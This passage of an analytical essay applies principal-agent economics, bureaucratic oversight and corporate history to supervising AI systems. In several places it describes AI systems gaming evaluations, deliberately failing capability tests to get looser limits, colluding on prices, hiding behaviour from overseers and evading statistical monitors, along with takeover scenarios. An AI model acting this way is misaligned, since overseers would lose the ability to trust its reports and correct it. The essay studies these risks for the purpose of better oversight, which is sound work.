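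His evidence from language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But Li and colleagues' tests suggest that a model that can recognize an act as unethical may still commit it. A model might also seek power without reasoning about power in general terms. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting* compares this to a chess program, which can play endgames well without thinking about "endgames".

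### Intelligence and other advantages

Even a system that wanted power might not get it. Grace doubts that superior intelligence eventually outweighs money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule over them, Mensa isn't a major force in the world, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

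She attributes most human power to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it. We should therefore not expect a single system slightly more intelligent than any human to invent better weapons than a whole society can. The system may not even be paid for its work, since the money would go to its owners.

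Some of these comparisons are less relevant because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, and von Neumann couldn't make 100,000 copies of himself. Grace accepts that numbers matter. She thinks AI systems with slightly more total capability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating.

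That leaves money, access and trust, which people can withhold. Grace expects people to avoid systems they can't trust wherever humans with simpler tools do nearly as well. Greenblatt expects people to give AI systems wide access because doing so will be so productive. Both could be right about different jobs, and the dangerous jobs are those where an untrustworthy system is much better than the alternative. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find disaster overwhelmingly likely.

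### Limiting power before solving alignment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prioritize limiting the power of AI systems over aligning them. They compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as a separate species (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform society over decades and describes preparations for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track".

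Their prediction about the economy relies on obstacles between inventing a capability and using it widely. Companies have to build products, reorganize their work and comply with regulations. If the prediction is right, people will have time to find out what a system does badly before they depend on it.

They recommend resilience, which means strengthening many separate defenses throughout society. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast this with trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Three independent defenses that each stop 70 percent of attacks together let through 2.7 percent, while a single defense that stops 95 percent lets through 5 percent. The essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, but the arithmetic also applies to a misaligned system, unless the system can defeat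 all three defenses in the same way.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI may affect the world gradually at first, but that this doesn't make it normal or easy to control. Slow early effects are weak evidence about later stages. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less thorough within a year of a new productivity goal. This shows that people can relax their control quickly when speed is rewarded, though one enthusiastic company doesn't refute a prediction about the whole economy.

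Limits on a system's power have a major advantage over alignment because they don't require anyone to know the system's goals. A payment system that can't transfer more than $1,000 without approval can't steal a million dollars in one unapproved transfer, whatever its goals. But the overseer still has to understand what she is approving, and limits do little to prevent the gradual catastrophe Christiano describes, in which people remove them one at a time.

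### When the same mismatch does less harm

Speed can make a minor flaw in a system's objective do major harm. Suppose a purchasing system wastes $10 on every order because its objective is slightly wrong. If it places 20 orders a day and somebody audits it every 30 days, it wastes at most $6,000 before the audit. If it places 20,000 orders a day, it wastes up to $6 million. To keep the loss at $6,000, the company would have to audit it about every 43 minutes.

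A company that loses money because its AI system pursued the wrong objective can correct the objective and earn the money back. But if a system destroys the only copy of a hospital's records, no later audit can restore them. When actions are reversible, overseers can learn from mistakes, so they don't need to recognize every bad decision in advance. Backups, trial periods and delays before an action takes effect reduce the capability an overseer needs.

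Rivals provide another check. If one shop's pricing system overcharges customers, they can go elsewhere, and competitors have a reason to tell them about the overcharging. This check fails if all the shops use the same system. Greenblatt expects different AI systems to share many tendencies because companies train new models partly on material from old ones. He says that Google DeepMind's models kept becoming despondent about their failures even after researchers removed every visible example of despondency from that part of their training data.

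Competition also makes precautions more expensive. A 24-hour delay on large payments would barely affect a landlord, but it would put a stock trading firm out of business if its rivals didn't have one. The landlord can therefore control a slightly misaligned system with a simple rule, while the trading firm needs either a better-aligned system or a regulator that imposes the delay on its rivals too.

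## What does economics say about agents who know more than their principals?

People have long hired doctors, lawyers and fund managers who know more than they do. In economics, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting such agents to act as the person who hired them, the principal, wishes. The agent may do things the principal can't see, such as slacking, or know things she doesn't, such as how easy a job is. If principals usually lose little by relying on better-informed agents, a capability gap between AI systems and their overseers should worry us less.

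### Hidden effort and agency rents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden effort with a gold mine. A miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold. His chance of the larger find is two in three if he works hard and one in three if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of $10. The owner sees how much gold he finds but not how hard he works.

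If she could see the effort, she would pay him $10 for it and keep $1,490 on average. Because she can't, she has to offer a bonus for the larger find. A bonus of $30 is just enough, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by a third, which is worth $10 to him. (Rauba and colleagues put the minimum at $100, but $30 is enough for a miner who cares only about his average earnings.) He then collects $20 on average for work that costs him $10, and she keeps $1,480. The extra $10 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to employ it.

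The miner gets this rent only because the owner can't make him pay for failure. If she could charge him $10 for a small find and pay him $20 for a large one, he would have the same reason to work hard, but his average pay would be $10.

A more capable miner may earn a smaller rent or a larger one.

| Chance of a large find with hard work | Chance without it | Bonus needed | Agency rent | Owner's average profit |
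|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | $30 | $10 | $1,480 |
| 90% | 33% | $18 | $6 | $1,834 |
| 90% | 80% | $100 | $80 | $1,760 |

The miner who usually succeeds even when he slacks earns the largest rent, because the owner can tell so little about his effort from his results. The owner still makes $280 more with him than with the least capable miner.

Delegation has costs beyond rents. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 definition of agency costs also includes the principal's spending on monitoring and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently than she would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this definition to AI. Bonuses are the usual remedy for human managers, but they don't affect a system that has no use for money. Developers can instead reward a system during training, but how well this works depends heavily on what they can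 measure.

### Several tasks and one measure

Suppose a teacher divides her day between drilling pupils for a test and teaching them to reason, and the school can measure only the test results. The pupils' benefit equals the hours she spends on drilling multiplied by the hours she spends on reasoning, so neither is much use without the other.

| Bonus for test results | Hours of drill | Hours of reasoning | Benefit to pupils |
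|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Large | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent's tasks compete for its effort and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. The best contract may therefore use weaker incentives than the measurements would allow. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) concludes that concentrating on what developers can measure may make an AI system worse at what they can't.

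*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this model to AI. The system has limited effort and allocates it based partly on the evaluation and partly on its designers' real aims. Suppose it has 10 units of effort for two equally important qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only one quality and the system gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real aims, it will spend 8 units on the measured quality and 2 on the other. The total value will be 4.24 instead of a possible 4.47. With four times as much effort, it would produce 8.49 instead of 8.94, so the designers' loss and the value they receive would both double.

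Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations cover less as systems acquire more tools, because tools interact. Suppose every tool needs a check, one pair of tools in ten needs another, and developers can run only as many checks as there are tools. They can then do 51 percent of the needed checks with 20 tools, but only 9 percent with 200. These percentages don't reflect how much each missing check matters, and one test of the finished product may catch faults in many combinations at once. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system would stop gaming its evaluation and start undermining it.

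### Gaps in the contract

Nobody can write a contract that covers everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way, which neither the robot's reward nor the worker's contract covers. The robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for that, but the worker walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

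Courts, employers and social norms fill the gaps in human contracts with unwritten terms. By default, nothing does this for an AI system's objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into the system would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, a robot carrying boxes might be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes contained urgent medical supplies, but wrong if the patients who needed the supplies considered the vase sacred. They would rather build systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action.

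Language models have since become fairly good at predicting what people would condemn. Judging by Li and colleagues' tests, they may not be averse enough to doing it.

The law also requires human agents to share what they know. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent must tell the principal about any breach of its obligations to her. Such a duty would greatly narrow a knowledge gap, but people obey it partly because courts can punish them if they don't.

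### Hanson's objection and Armstrong's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Robin Hanson used this research to criticize Christiano's scenario of a gradual loss of control. Hanson found it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, as in the example with 10 and 40 units of effort. Christiano seemed to expect losses to grow so much faster than gains that people would end up far worse off, but Hanson knew of no support for this in the literature. He wrote that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic", other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents and agency failures in those models are still typically modest.

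Hanson asks us to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable agents. He thinks anyone who considers AI radically different should have to argue for that view.

In his reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong cites real child monarchs who were deposed. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Economists mostly study agents whom institutions can punish for serious abuse, and Armstrong argues that most of this research is irrelevant without such institutions.

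Armstrong's examples show that agents sometimes ruin their principals, but not that a wider gap in wisdom makes this more likely. As one of his readers pointed out, we would have to know whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. If they didn't, the gap probably wasn't the cause.

Another reader made the more damaging point that the agents in Hanson's evidence, which comes from economic models, may be perfectly rational but usually have very few options. The miner could be a genius and still have only two choices, to work or to slack. We can't use a model that leaves out coups to learn whether smarter agents would be more likely to stage one.

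Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem, as it would have been to worry about cars in the year 1000. That argument is much weaker now that companies run AI agents whose failures researchers can study.

### What the models leave out

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature to see whether it counted against Christiano's scenario or the older fear of a sudden catastrophe. They concluded that it provided little evidence about either.

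Christiano said that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents and gradually gain more influence over the future than people have. Economists measure the size of an agent's rents, but not what the agent later does with them. For example, no measure of agency rents would include the harm done by an employee who bought a gun with her wages and shot her employer.

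Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Models of limited rationality usually limit both parties equally or make the principal more capable, as when a firm exploits an individual's mistakes. An editor who recommended their review regretted that it didn't describe their search method, which matters because so many of its conclusions depend on papers not existing.

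They also found that a small change in the assumptions can change the conclusion, so they expect no general answer to how large AI systems' rents would be. They first wrote that agents would inevitably earn some rents, but corrected this after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model in which agents earn none.

Most of the literature assumes that somebody will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable for systems about as intelligent as people, and argued that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. A reader doubted that people would stop so quickly. Users of an unreliable payment system would probably notice the problem quickly, but the clients of Christiano's manipulative advisers might not.

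Hanson answered that critics could dismiss any theory by saying that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions are sensitive to them. This is a reasonable objection to the charge of brittleness, but it doesn't supply the missing models of weaker principals.

### Actions the principal never considered

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson contrast this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The principal's problem here is unawareness, and a model that assumes she knows every action can't be used to estimate how likely such a surprise is.

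The few existing models of unawareness seem uninformative. In one, an employer loses because it doesn't know that an employee can improve short-term results at the employer's later expense. Several economists said that such conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions.

Hanson disagreed. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have plenty of reason to model this unawareness if ignoring it made their models fail badly. He concluded that either unawareness of what AI systems can do is very different in kind or scale, or modeling it would be a real contribution. He added that supply and demand is also a simple model, and very useful. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the sudden catastrophe scenario involves unawareness on an unusual scale and that this counts against it, but said that such unawareness follows fairly naturally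 from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

Newer work supports Hanson's view that such models can be informative. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) describes an agent that hides some of its options from a principal who thinks she knows them all. Suppose the agent can produce $100 of output at a cost of $20. If the principal can't verify costs, the agent can claim that the work costs nearly $100 and keep almost all of the $80 surplus. Even if she can verify them, the agent can secure at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the largest possible surplus by choosing which options to reveal, a fraction that is hard to guess from the assumptions.

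However, Deng and Li assume that no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal and that she can check whether the agent delivers the results she expects. The worst the agent can do is take all her profit, so their model excludes anything like the loss of the oxygen.

A principal who at least knows that her list of the agent's possible actions may be incomplete can protect herself by paying the agent a fixed share of the output. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that this gives her the best guarantee, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains. Suppose she knows of one action, which produces $100 and costs the agent $10, and she offers a 40 percent share. The agent can make $30 from this action, so it will choose an unknown one only if it makes at least as much. Its 40 percent share must then be at least $30, so the output must be at least $75, of which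 she keeps at least $45. But this protects her only if the measured output includes everything she cares about. For example, the contract would still pay the agent for an unknown action that raised the output by using up the oxygen.

### Competition among copies

A company can copy an AI system far more easily than it can train another skilled worker, so Carlier and Davidson thought competition might keep rents low. Suppose a job costs a system $4, but the principal believes it costs $10. A single system could charge $10 and keep $6. If several copies bid for the job, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to $4.

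Competition helps less when effort is hidden. If 1,000 miners offered to work for a bonus of $20 instead of $30, the owner should refuse, because at $20 a miner gains about $3 on average by working hard and about $7 by slacking.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that, as automated work becomes abundant, rents will go to those who can verify the work and take responsibility for it. But if only AI systems could verify the work, some of the rents might return to them.

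Collusion could restore the rents that competition removes. If every copy asks for $10, the principal learns nothing from comparing bids. Hanson lists easy coordination between agents as one factor that worsens agency problems, and copies of one model may reason so similarly that they can coordinate without communicating. Claude Opus 4.8's price cartels in the vending-machine simulation make collusion more plausible.

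A principal can sometimes prevent collusion by employing agents that differ. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how to set two AI systems against each other without knowing how biased either one is. Suppose one aims 1 unit too high and the other 1 unit too low, so their squared errors add to 2. If each system's reward depends in the right way on the difference between their actions, the total can fall to 0.02 or less. The principal must know how the two biases are related, and the biases must point in opposite directions. Two copies of the same system would presumably be wrong in the same direction, so the method would fail.

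### Models with weaker principals

Several works from 2026 apply agency theory to AI, but few deal with a principal who is weaker than the agent. The article with the gold mine calls for using the theory but doesn't model such a principal. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to run and how much computation to use. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) models a principal who knows how the world works and an agent who is mistaken about it, the reverse of the usual worry about AI.

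Bergemann and colleagues come closer. In the shifted-target model, the designer's best ceiling for a system with bias b is 1 − b. They extend this to a designer who knows neither the system's bias nor its capability and has to rely on tests. A system can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its capability.

Suppose half of all systems can take actions up to 0.8 and have a bias of 0.1, while the other half can take actions up to 1 and have a bias of 0.4. The designer would like to limit the more capable systems to 0.6 and let the less capable ones go up to 0.8. But the more capable systems would deliberately fail a capability test to get the higher ceiling, so she can do no better than a single ceiling of about 0.71 for all systems. If the more capable systems had the smaller bias, they would have no reason to hide their ability, and she would do as well as if she knew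 everything about them. Capability tests are therefore least useful for setting limits when misalignment grows with capability.

Bergemann and colleagues also model a weak monitor that supervises a stronger system on a person's behalf. The monitor doesn't know the right action and couldn't take it, and it has its own bias. The table gives the person's average loss when the system's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1.

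| What the monitor controls | Person's average loss |
|---|---|
| Whether the system may act at all | 0.090 |
| Which actions the system may choose | 0.063 |
| The system's rewards | 0.010 |

Without the system, the person would lose 0.083 by always taking the same middling action. A monitor that can only approve or reject therefore leaves the person worse off in this case than having no system, because the monitor's own bias leads it to approve a system that the person should reject. A monitor that controls the rewards reduces the loss to 0.010, and the loss would stay there even if the system's bias were far larger.

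However, the monitor in this model knows the system's bias exactly, and the system responds to rewards exactly as predicted. These are the conditions a real overseer would find hardest to meet. An overseer who is much less capable than the system is probably more like the principal Deng and Li describe, who never suspects that the agent is hiding something.

Greater capability may also change which decisions an agent faces. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that delegating can be a mistake even if the principal would be right to trust the agent with every problem she would face herself, because the agent may be able to do things she can't, and this could lead to worse problems. For example, a shopkeeper might safely let an AI system set her prices but regret it if the system could also borrow money in her name.

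## What do bureaucracies show about supervising experts?

Economists have few models of a principal who is less capable than her agent, but such principals have long been common in government. Most health ministers have never run a hospital, while the officials who advise them may have spent 30 years working on hospital budgets.

The German sociologist Max Weber thought politicians were at a lasting disadvantage when supervising trained officials. In *Economy and Society* (1921–22), he wrote that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or the people, faces such officials as a dilettante faces experts. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes the officials he had in mind as a professional, disciplined and rule-bound body with special competence.

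Weber added that officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Some secrecy is necessary, as in diplomacy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond such cases, and that a badly informed parliament suited them. An agent can therefore increase its knowledge advantage by controlling what its overseer sees. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's warning that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance". Weber attributed this advance to bureaucracy's unique ability to run a complex industrial society. Weber did not estimate how much harm the master's ignorance does.

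### A bureau that alone knows its costs

The economist William Niskanen tried to work this out in an article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968), and then in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation and power grow with it. In his model, the legislature buys the bureau's whole output for a single sum, and only the bureau knows what the work costs.

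Suppose a city council values the first load of road repairs at $200 and each further load at $1 less than the one before. If a load costs $100, the council should buy 100 loads for $10,000. These are worth about $15,000 to it, so it gains about $5,000. But the bureau offers 200 loads for $20,000 or nothing. Since 200 loads are worth about $20,000 to the council, it has no reason to refuse. The second hundred loads cost $10,000 but are worth only about $5,000, which cancels the gain from the first hundred.

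Niskanen's own table contains the same totals, although he assumed that costs rise with output. He pointed out that a bureau in this position has no "fat", so an analysis of its costs would find no waste. An auditor would see that the bureau had made every repair as cheaply as possible, but would have to know what the repairs were worth to notice that it had made too many.

Under these assumptions a bureau produces at most twice the efficient output, but its budget can be more than twice the efficient one. If a load costs only $50, the council should buy 150 loads for $7,500. The bureau can instead get $20,000 for 200 loads, which is 2.7 times the efficient budget. Those loads cost $10,000 to provide, and the other $10,000 is an agency rent that the bureau can spend on unnecessary staff.

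### Changing the terms of the bargain

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, kept Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau but objected that his legislature behaves irrationally. It discloses the most it would pay for every quantity and then lets the bureau choose. Real legislatures make the final decision and can also decide how the bargaining proceeds. (Niskanen's book did consider this to some extent. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes that it began with passive legislators and later let them pursue their own interests.)

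A legislature can insist on paying a flat price per unit. It can also make the bureau state how much it would supply at each price before the bureau learns what the legislature wants. The table applies Miller and Moe's reasoning to the road repairs, assuming a load really costs $50.

| Terms | Loads | Budget | Budget beyond the real cost | Council's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer by the bureau | 200 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
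| Flat price, council reveals its demand first | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Flat price, bureau names its terms first | 150 | $7,500 | $0 | $11,250 |

If the bureau knows the council's demand, it claims that a load costs $100, because no other flat price would bring it a larger budget. If it doesn't know the demand, a padded price might lose the order. In the model, its best response is to offer, at every price, as much as that price would pay for, which reveals its real costs. The council then gets the efficient result without learning anything about road repair.

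The flat price works even if legislators adopt it out of ignorance, because it prevents the bureau from making an all-or-nothing offer. Miller and Moe mention that American legislators choosing between aircraft considered a fixed price for each type, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier. They also warn against reforms that require legislators to state their aims more clearly, since a bureau can use that information to get more money.

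Miller and Moe's reply shows that Niskanen's result depends on how the two sides bargain as well as on who knows more. Their reply is itself a model, and they call for research into how legislatures actually behave. They think many legislative committees may attract members who want more of a service than other legislators do. If so, the committee itself may be the reason a bureau grows too large. An AI company that profits from a system's work may be a lenient overseer for a similar reason.

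The council in this example can count repairs and recognize a good one. It also knows what the bureau wants. Miller and Moe consider this a considerable advantage for legislators, because a bureau always wants a larger budget, while the legislature's wishes change with its membership and with public opinion. An advanced AI system could instead have this advantage over its developers. They may not know what it pursues, but it has learned from a vast amount of writing what people like them tend to approve.

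### Inspections and complaints

Legislators monitor officials as well as bargaining with them, and McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compare two ways of doing so. In a "police patrol", legislators look for problems themselves, for example by inspecting a sample of an agency's decisions. In a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that alarms are more efficient for Congress, so a legislature that holds few inspections may still control its agencies. The terms are still used, and a Congressional Research Service oversight manual (2026) has a section on them.

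Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them each harm one person. Inspectors who examine 200 decisions at random will come across two of the harmful ones on average. If half of the people harmed complain to the legislature, it receives 50 complaints. If only one in 100 recognizes the harm and complains, it receives one. Complaints therefore reveal more harmful decisions than these inspections only if more than 2 percent of the victims recognize the harm and report it.

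Legislators can also fix procedures in advance. A law might require an agency to announce its plans, publish its evidence and wait for objections before acting. Hall and Miler (2008) note that legislators write more detailed laws when they doubt that an agency will follow their wishes. Such measures mean legislators have to intervene less often later, but they still have to in some cases, typically after somebody has reported a problem.

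Rival agencies can help a legislature that doesn't know what the work should cost. Niskanen wanted bureaus to compete for each other's work, with the legislature moving tasks to whichever performed better. He complained that reformers did the opposite by merging agencies with similar functions. Miller and Moe disagreed with much of his analysis, but they also found that competition among public bureaus always helps in their model.

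Finally, politicians can appoint officials who share their aims. In the shifted-target model, this means choosing an agent with a small bias.

Scholars still dispute whether all this keeps officials under control. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one group who assume that experts will systematically mislead legislators, and another who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for it. The effect is hard to measure because researchers must first judge whether an agency has done its job well, which legislators also find difficult.

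### Waiting times in the English health service

England's National Health Service provides a well-documented case of a proxy objective under heavy pressure. In 2001 the government began publishing star ratings for trusts, the local organizations that run hospitals and ambulances. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a few, including waiting times, mattered most. Managers who missed them risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt the system, so they could be compared with England.

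Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence on what happened.

| Target | Reported result | Gaming | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than 4 hours in the department | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside | A report by the health inspectorate |
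| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening cases within 8 minutes | Lowest trusts rose from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of trusts appear to have "corrected" some times to under 8 minutes | An odd spike in the recorded times |
| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody in England by March 2003, against 10% to 22% elsewhere in the UK | Nine trusts wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records | Outside pressure in five cases, the trusts themselves in four |
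| New eye patients get an appointment in time | One large hospital met the target | It cancelled and delayed follow-up visits, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years | Forms recording clinical incidents |

The adjusted waiting lists are weaker evidence against star ratings than they look, because auditors reported them in 2001, and at three of the trusts the practice had already gone on for about three years or more. The eye hospital is the most serious case, and probably more patients lost their sight there than were reported.

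The improvements were partly real. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* compared England with Scotland and found that waits in England fell after the policy began, including shorter waits that the policy did not focus on. According to a seminar summary from the Office of Health Economics (OHE 2016), the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a later study found no decline in quality as measured by deaths and readmissions. However, those measures would not include a patient who went blind at home. The policy resembles the early stage of the two-goods example, in which the principal gains overall while an omitted good declines.

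Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the trusts being rated. Official figures for 2004/05 put 96 percent of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they were seen within it. The government also had little incentive to look closely, since an audit might have made its own success look smaller. Bevan and Hood draw a parallel with the Soviet Union, where supervisors tolerated gaming by factories because their own superiors judged them by the same targets.

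Much of the gaming was discovered by chance. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that some doctors' offices refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead because their target was to see patients within 48 hours. Blair seemed to have been unaware of the practice.

The ambulance trusts' fraud was visible partly because it was clumsy. Accurate response times become gradually less frequent around the eight-minute mark, but altered ones cluster there. If the staff had spread the false times over the preceding few minutes, the spike would have disappeared. A more capable AI system might not make the same mistake.

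### How far the comparison goes

Officials may be easier to supervise than AI systems. A hospital manager who games a target presumably still doesn't want patients to go blind. If the manager is dismissed, the remaining colleagues know how the hospital works. But a company that withdraws an AI model loses every copy at once, so it may hesitate to withdraw a model that does most of the company's work.

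Officials also leak information about misconduct to their overseers. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely complete a visit without a useful tip from a member of staff. They think a visit to the Bristol hospital where many children died after heart surgery might have revealed the problem, because staff there were distressed by what was happening. Copies of one AI system might all regard the same conduct as acceptable, so none would have a reason to report it. Officials also risk losing their salaries or going to prison for misconduct. Developers can retrain an AI system instead, but that could give it a reason to hide its behavior.

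Other differences favor the overseer of an AI system. Developers can record everything a system does, test it thousands of times in the same situation, and go back to an earlier version. No minister can do this with a civil servant. What Weber called official secrets would therefore be harder for an AI system to keep, if someone can understand the records.

An AI system is hardest to oversee when the people it affects cannot recognize what it has done to them. Suppose a system sets drug doses for a million patients and, because of a flaw in its objective, raises their risk of a heart attack from 10 to 11 percent. It causes 10,000 extra heart attacks, but 100,000 of these patients would have had one anyway, so no patient who has one can tell whether the system caused it.

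Complaints would almost certainly fail here, because fire-alarm oversight depends on people knowing that something has harmed them and whom to blame. Even the eye patients, who almost certainly noticed what was happening to them, may not have known that a target had delayed their appointments.

Inspecting individual doses would probably fail too, since each might look reasonable. But an inspector could compare patients treated by the system with similar patients treated without it. A difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance with 1,000 patients in each group, but would be unmistakable with 100,000. Researchers could judge the English targets because Scotland had gone without them, and a health service that adopted an AI system everywhere at once would lose this kind of evidence. Someone would also have to think of measuring heart attacks, and wait until they happen.

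A system that knew about the comparison might also evade it. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and apparently could stop when he had reason to think he was suspected. Statistical monitoring of his patients' deaths would have identified him in 1988. But they argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the deaths below it. They recommend random visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure. Developers can similarly keep some tests secret, as Chen and colleagues did.

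Fixed procedures would partly work. A rule that gives patients 60 days to object achieves little if they can't see anything to object to. A maximum dose, or a required trial of the system in one region first, limits the damage even before anyone has identified the flaw. But such rules encourage evasion. Some English hospitals that had to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

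Rivals look more promising, because a second company's system could detect the pattern in the doses even if no patient can, and the company would have a commercial reason to report it. This check would fail if both systems had learned the same mistake, which Goel and colleagues found becomes more likely as models improve. If the systems disagreed, a human would still have to decide which was right, but she could order a trial instead of relying on their arguments.

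Miller and Moe's flat price would help little when the buyer can't judge the work. A council can pay by the load because it can tell whether the road has been repaired, but a hospital that paid for each dose without being able to tell which ones were harmful would pay for those too.

Choosing an agent with the right aims would work best, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the harm. But the overseer would have to know the agent's aims, and good results don't reveal them. Bevan and Hood note that when an NHS trust met its targets, ministers could not tell whether all was well or whether the trust had neglected whatever the targets didn't measure, met them in a way that defeated their purpose, or falsified the figures.

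Most of the gaming in their account came from managers who broadly shared the government's goals. By contrast, St George's, a hospital trust in London, twice reported failures in its own heart and lung transplant program and suspended the operations itself. Developers could train an AI system to be equally open by planting faults in its work and rewarding it for reporting them. But they would have no direct way to check whether it also reported faults they didn't know about.

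## Are firms a fair model of a powerful misaligned agent?

Unlike most public agencies, a private firm comes close to having a single clear objective, because profit is a number it can try to maximize. Some researchers therefore regard large firms as existing examples of misaligned artificial agents. If they are right, a few centuries of business history may show what happens when such agents grow more powerful than the people around them.

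### Firms as artificial agents

Kuipers (2012) argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that a corporation fits a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives and acts on its environment. A large corporation is also a separate agent from even its most powerful member. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if he and the company had been the same agent.

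Kuipers thought that competition gives firms a drive to survive, because firms without one disappear. He noted that a robot may or may not have such a drive. A firm also has no natural lifespan, so it can benefit from compound interest for longer than a person can. At 5 percent a year, $1 million grows to about $7 million in 40 years and about $1.5 billion in 150. Since a firm can't feel shame or guilt, the social pressure that restrains most people affects it only through its members. Some firms treat fines as an ordinary business cost, or lobby to change the laws that constrain them.

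Kuipers nevertheless considered the risk of a robot takeover very small. The worst outcome he could imagine from corporations was human subjugation, like that of dairy cows, rather than extinction, and he didn't think subjugation was inevitable. American law lets directors consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by shareholders' long-term interests. Firms therefore don't have to pursue profit alone, although many do.

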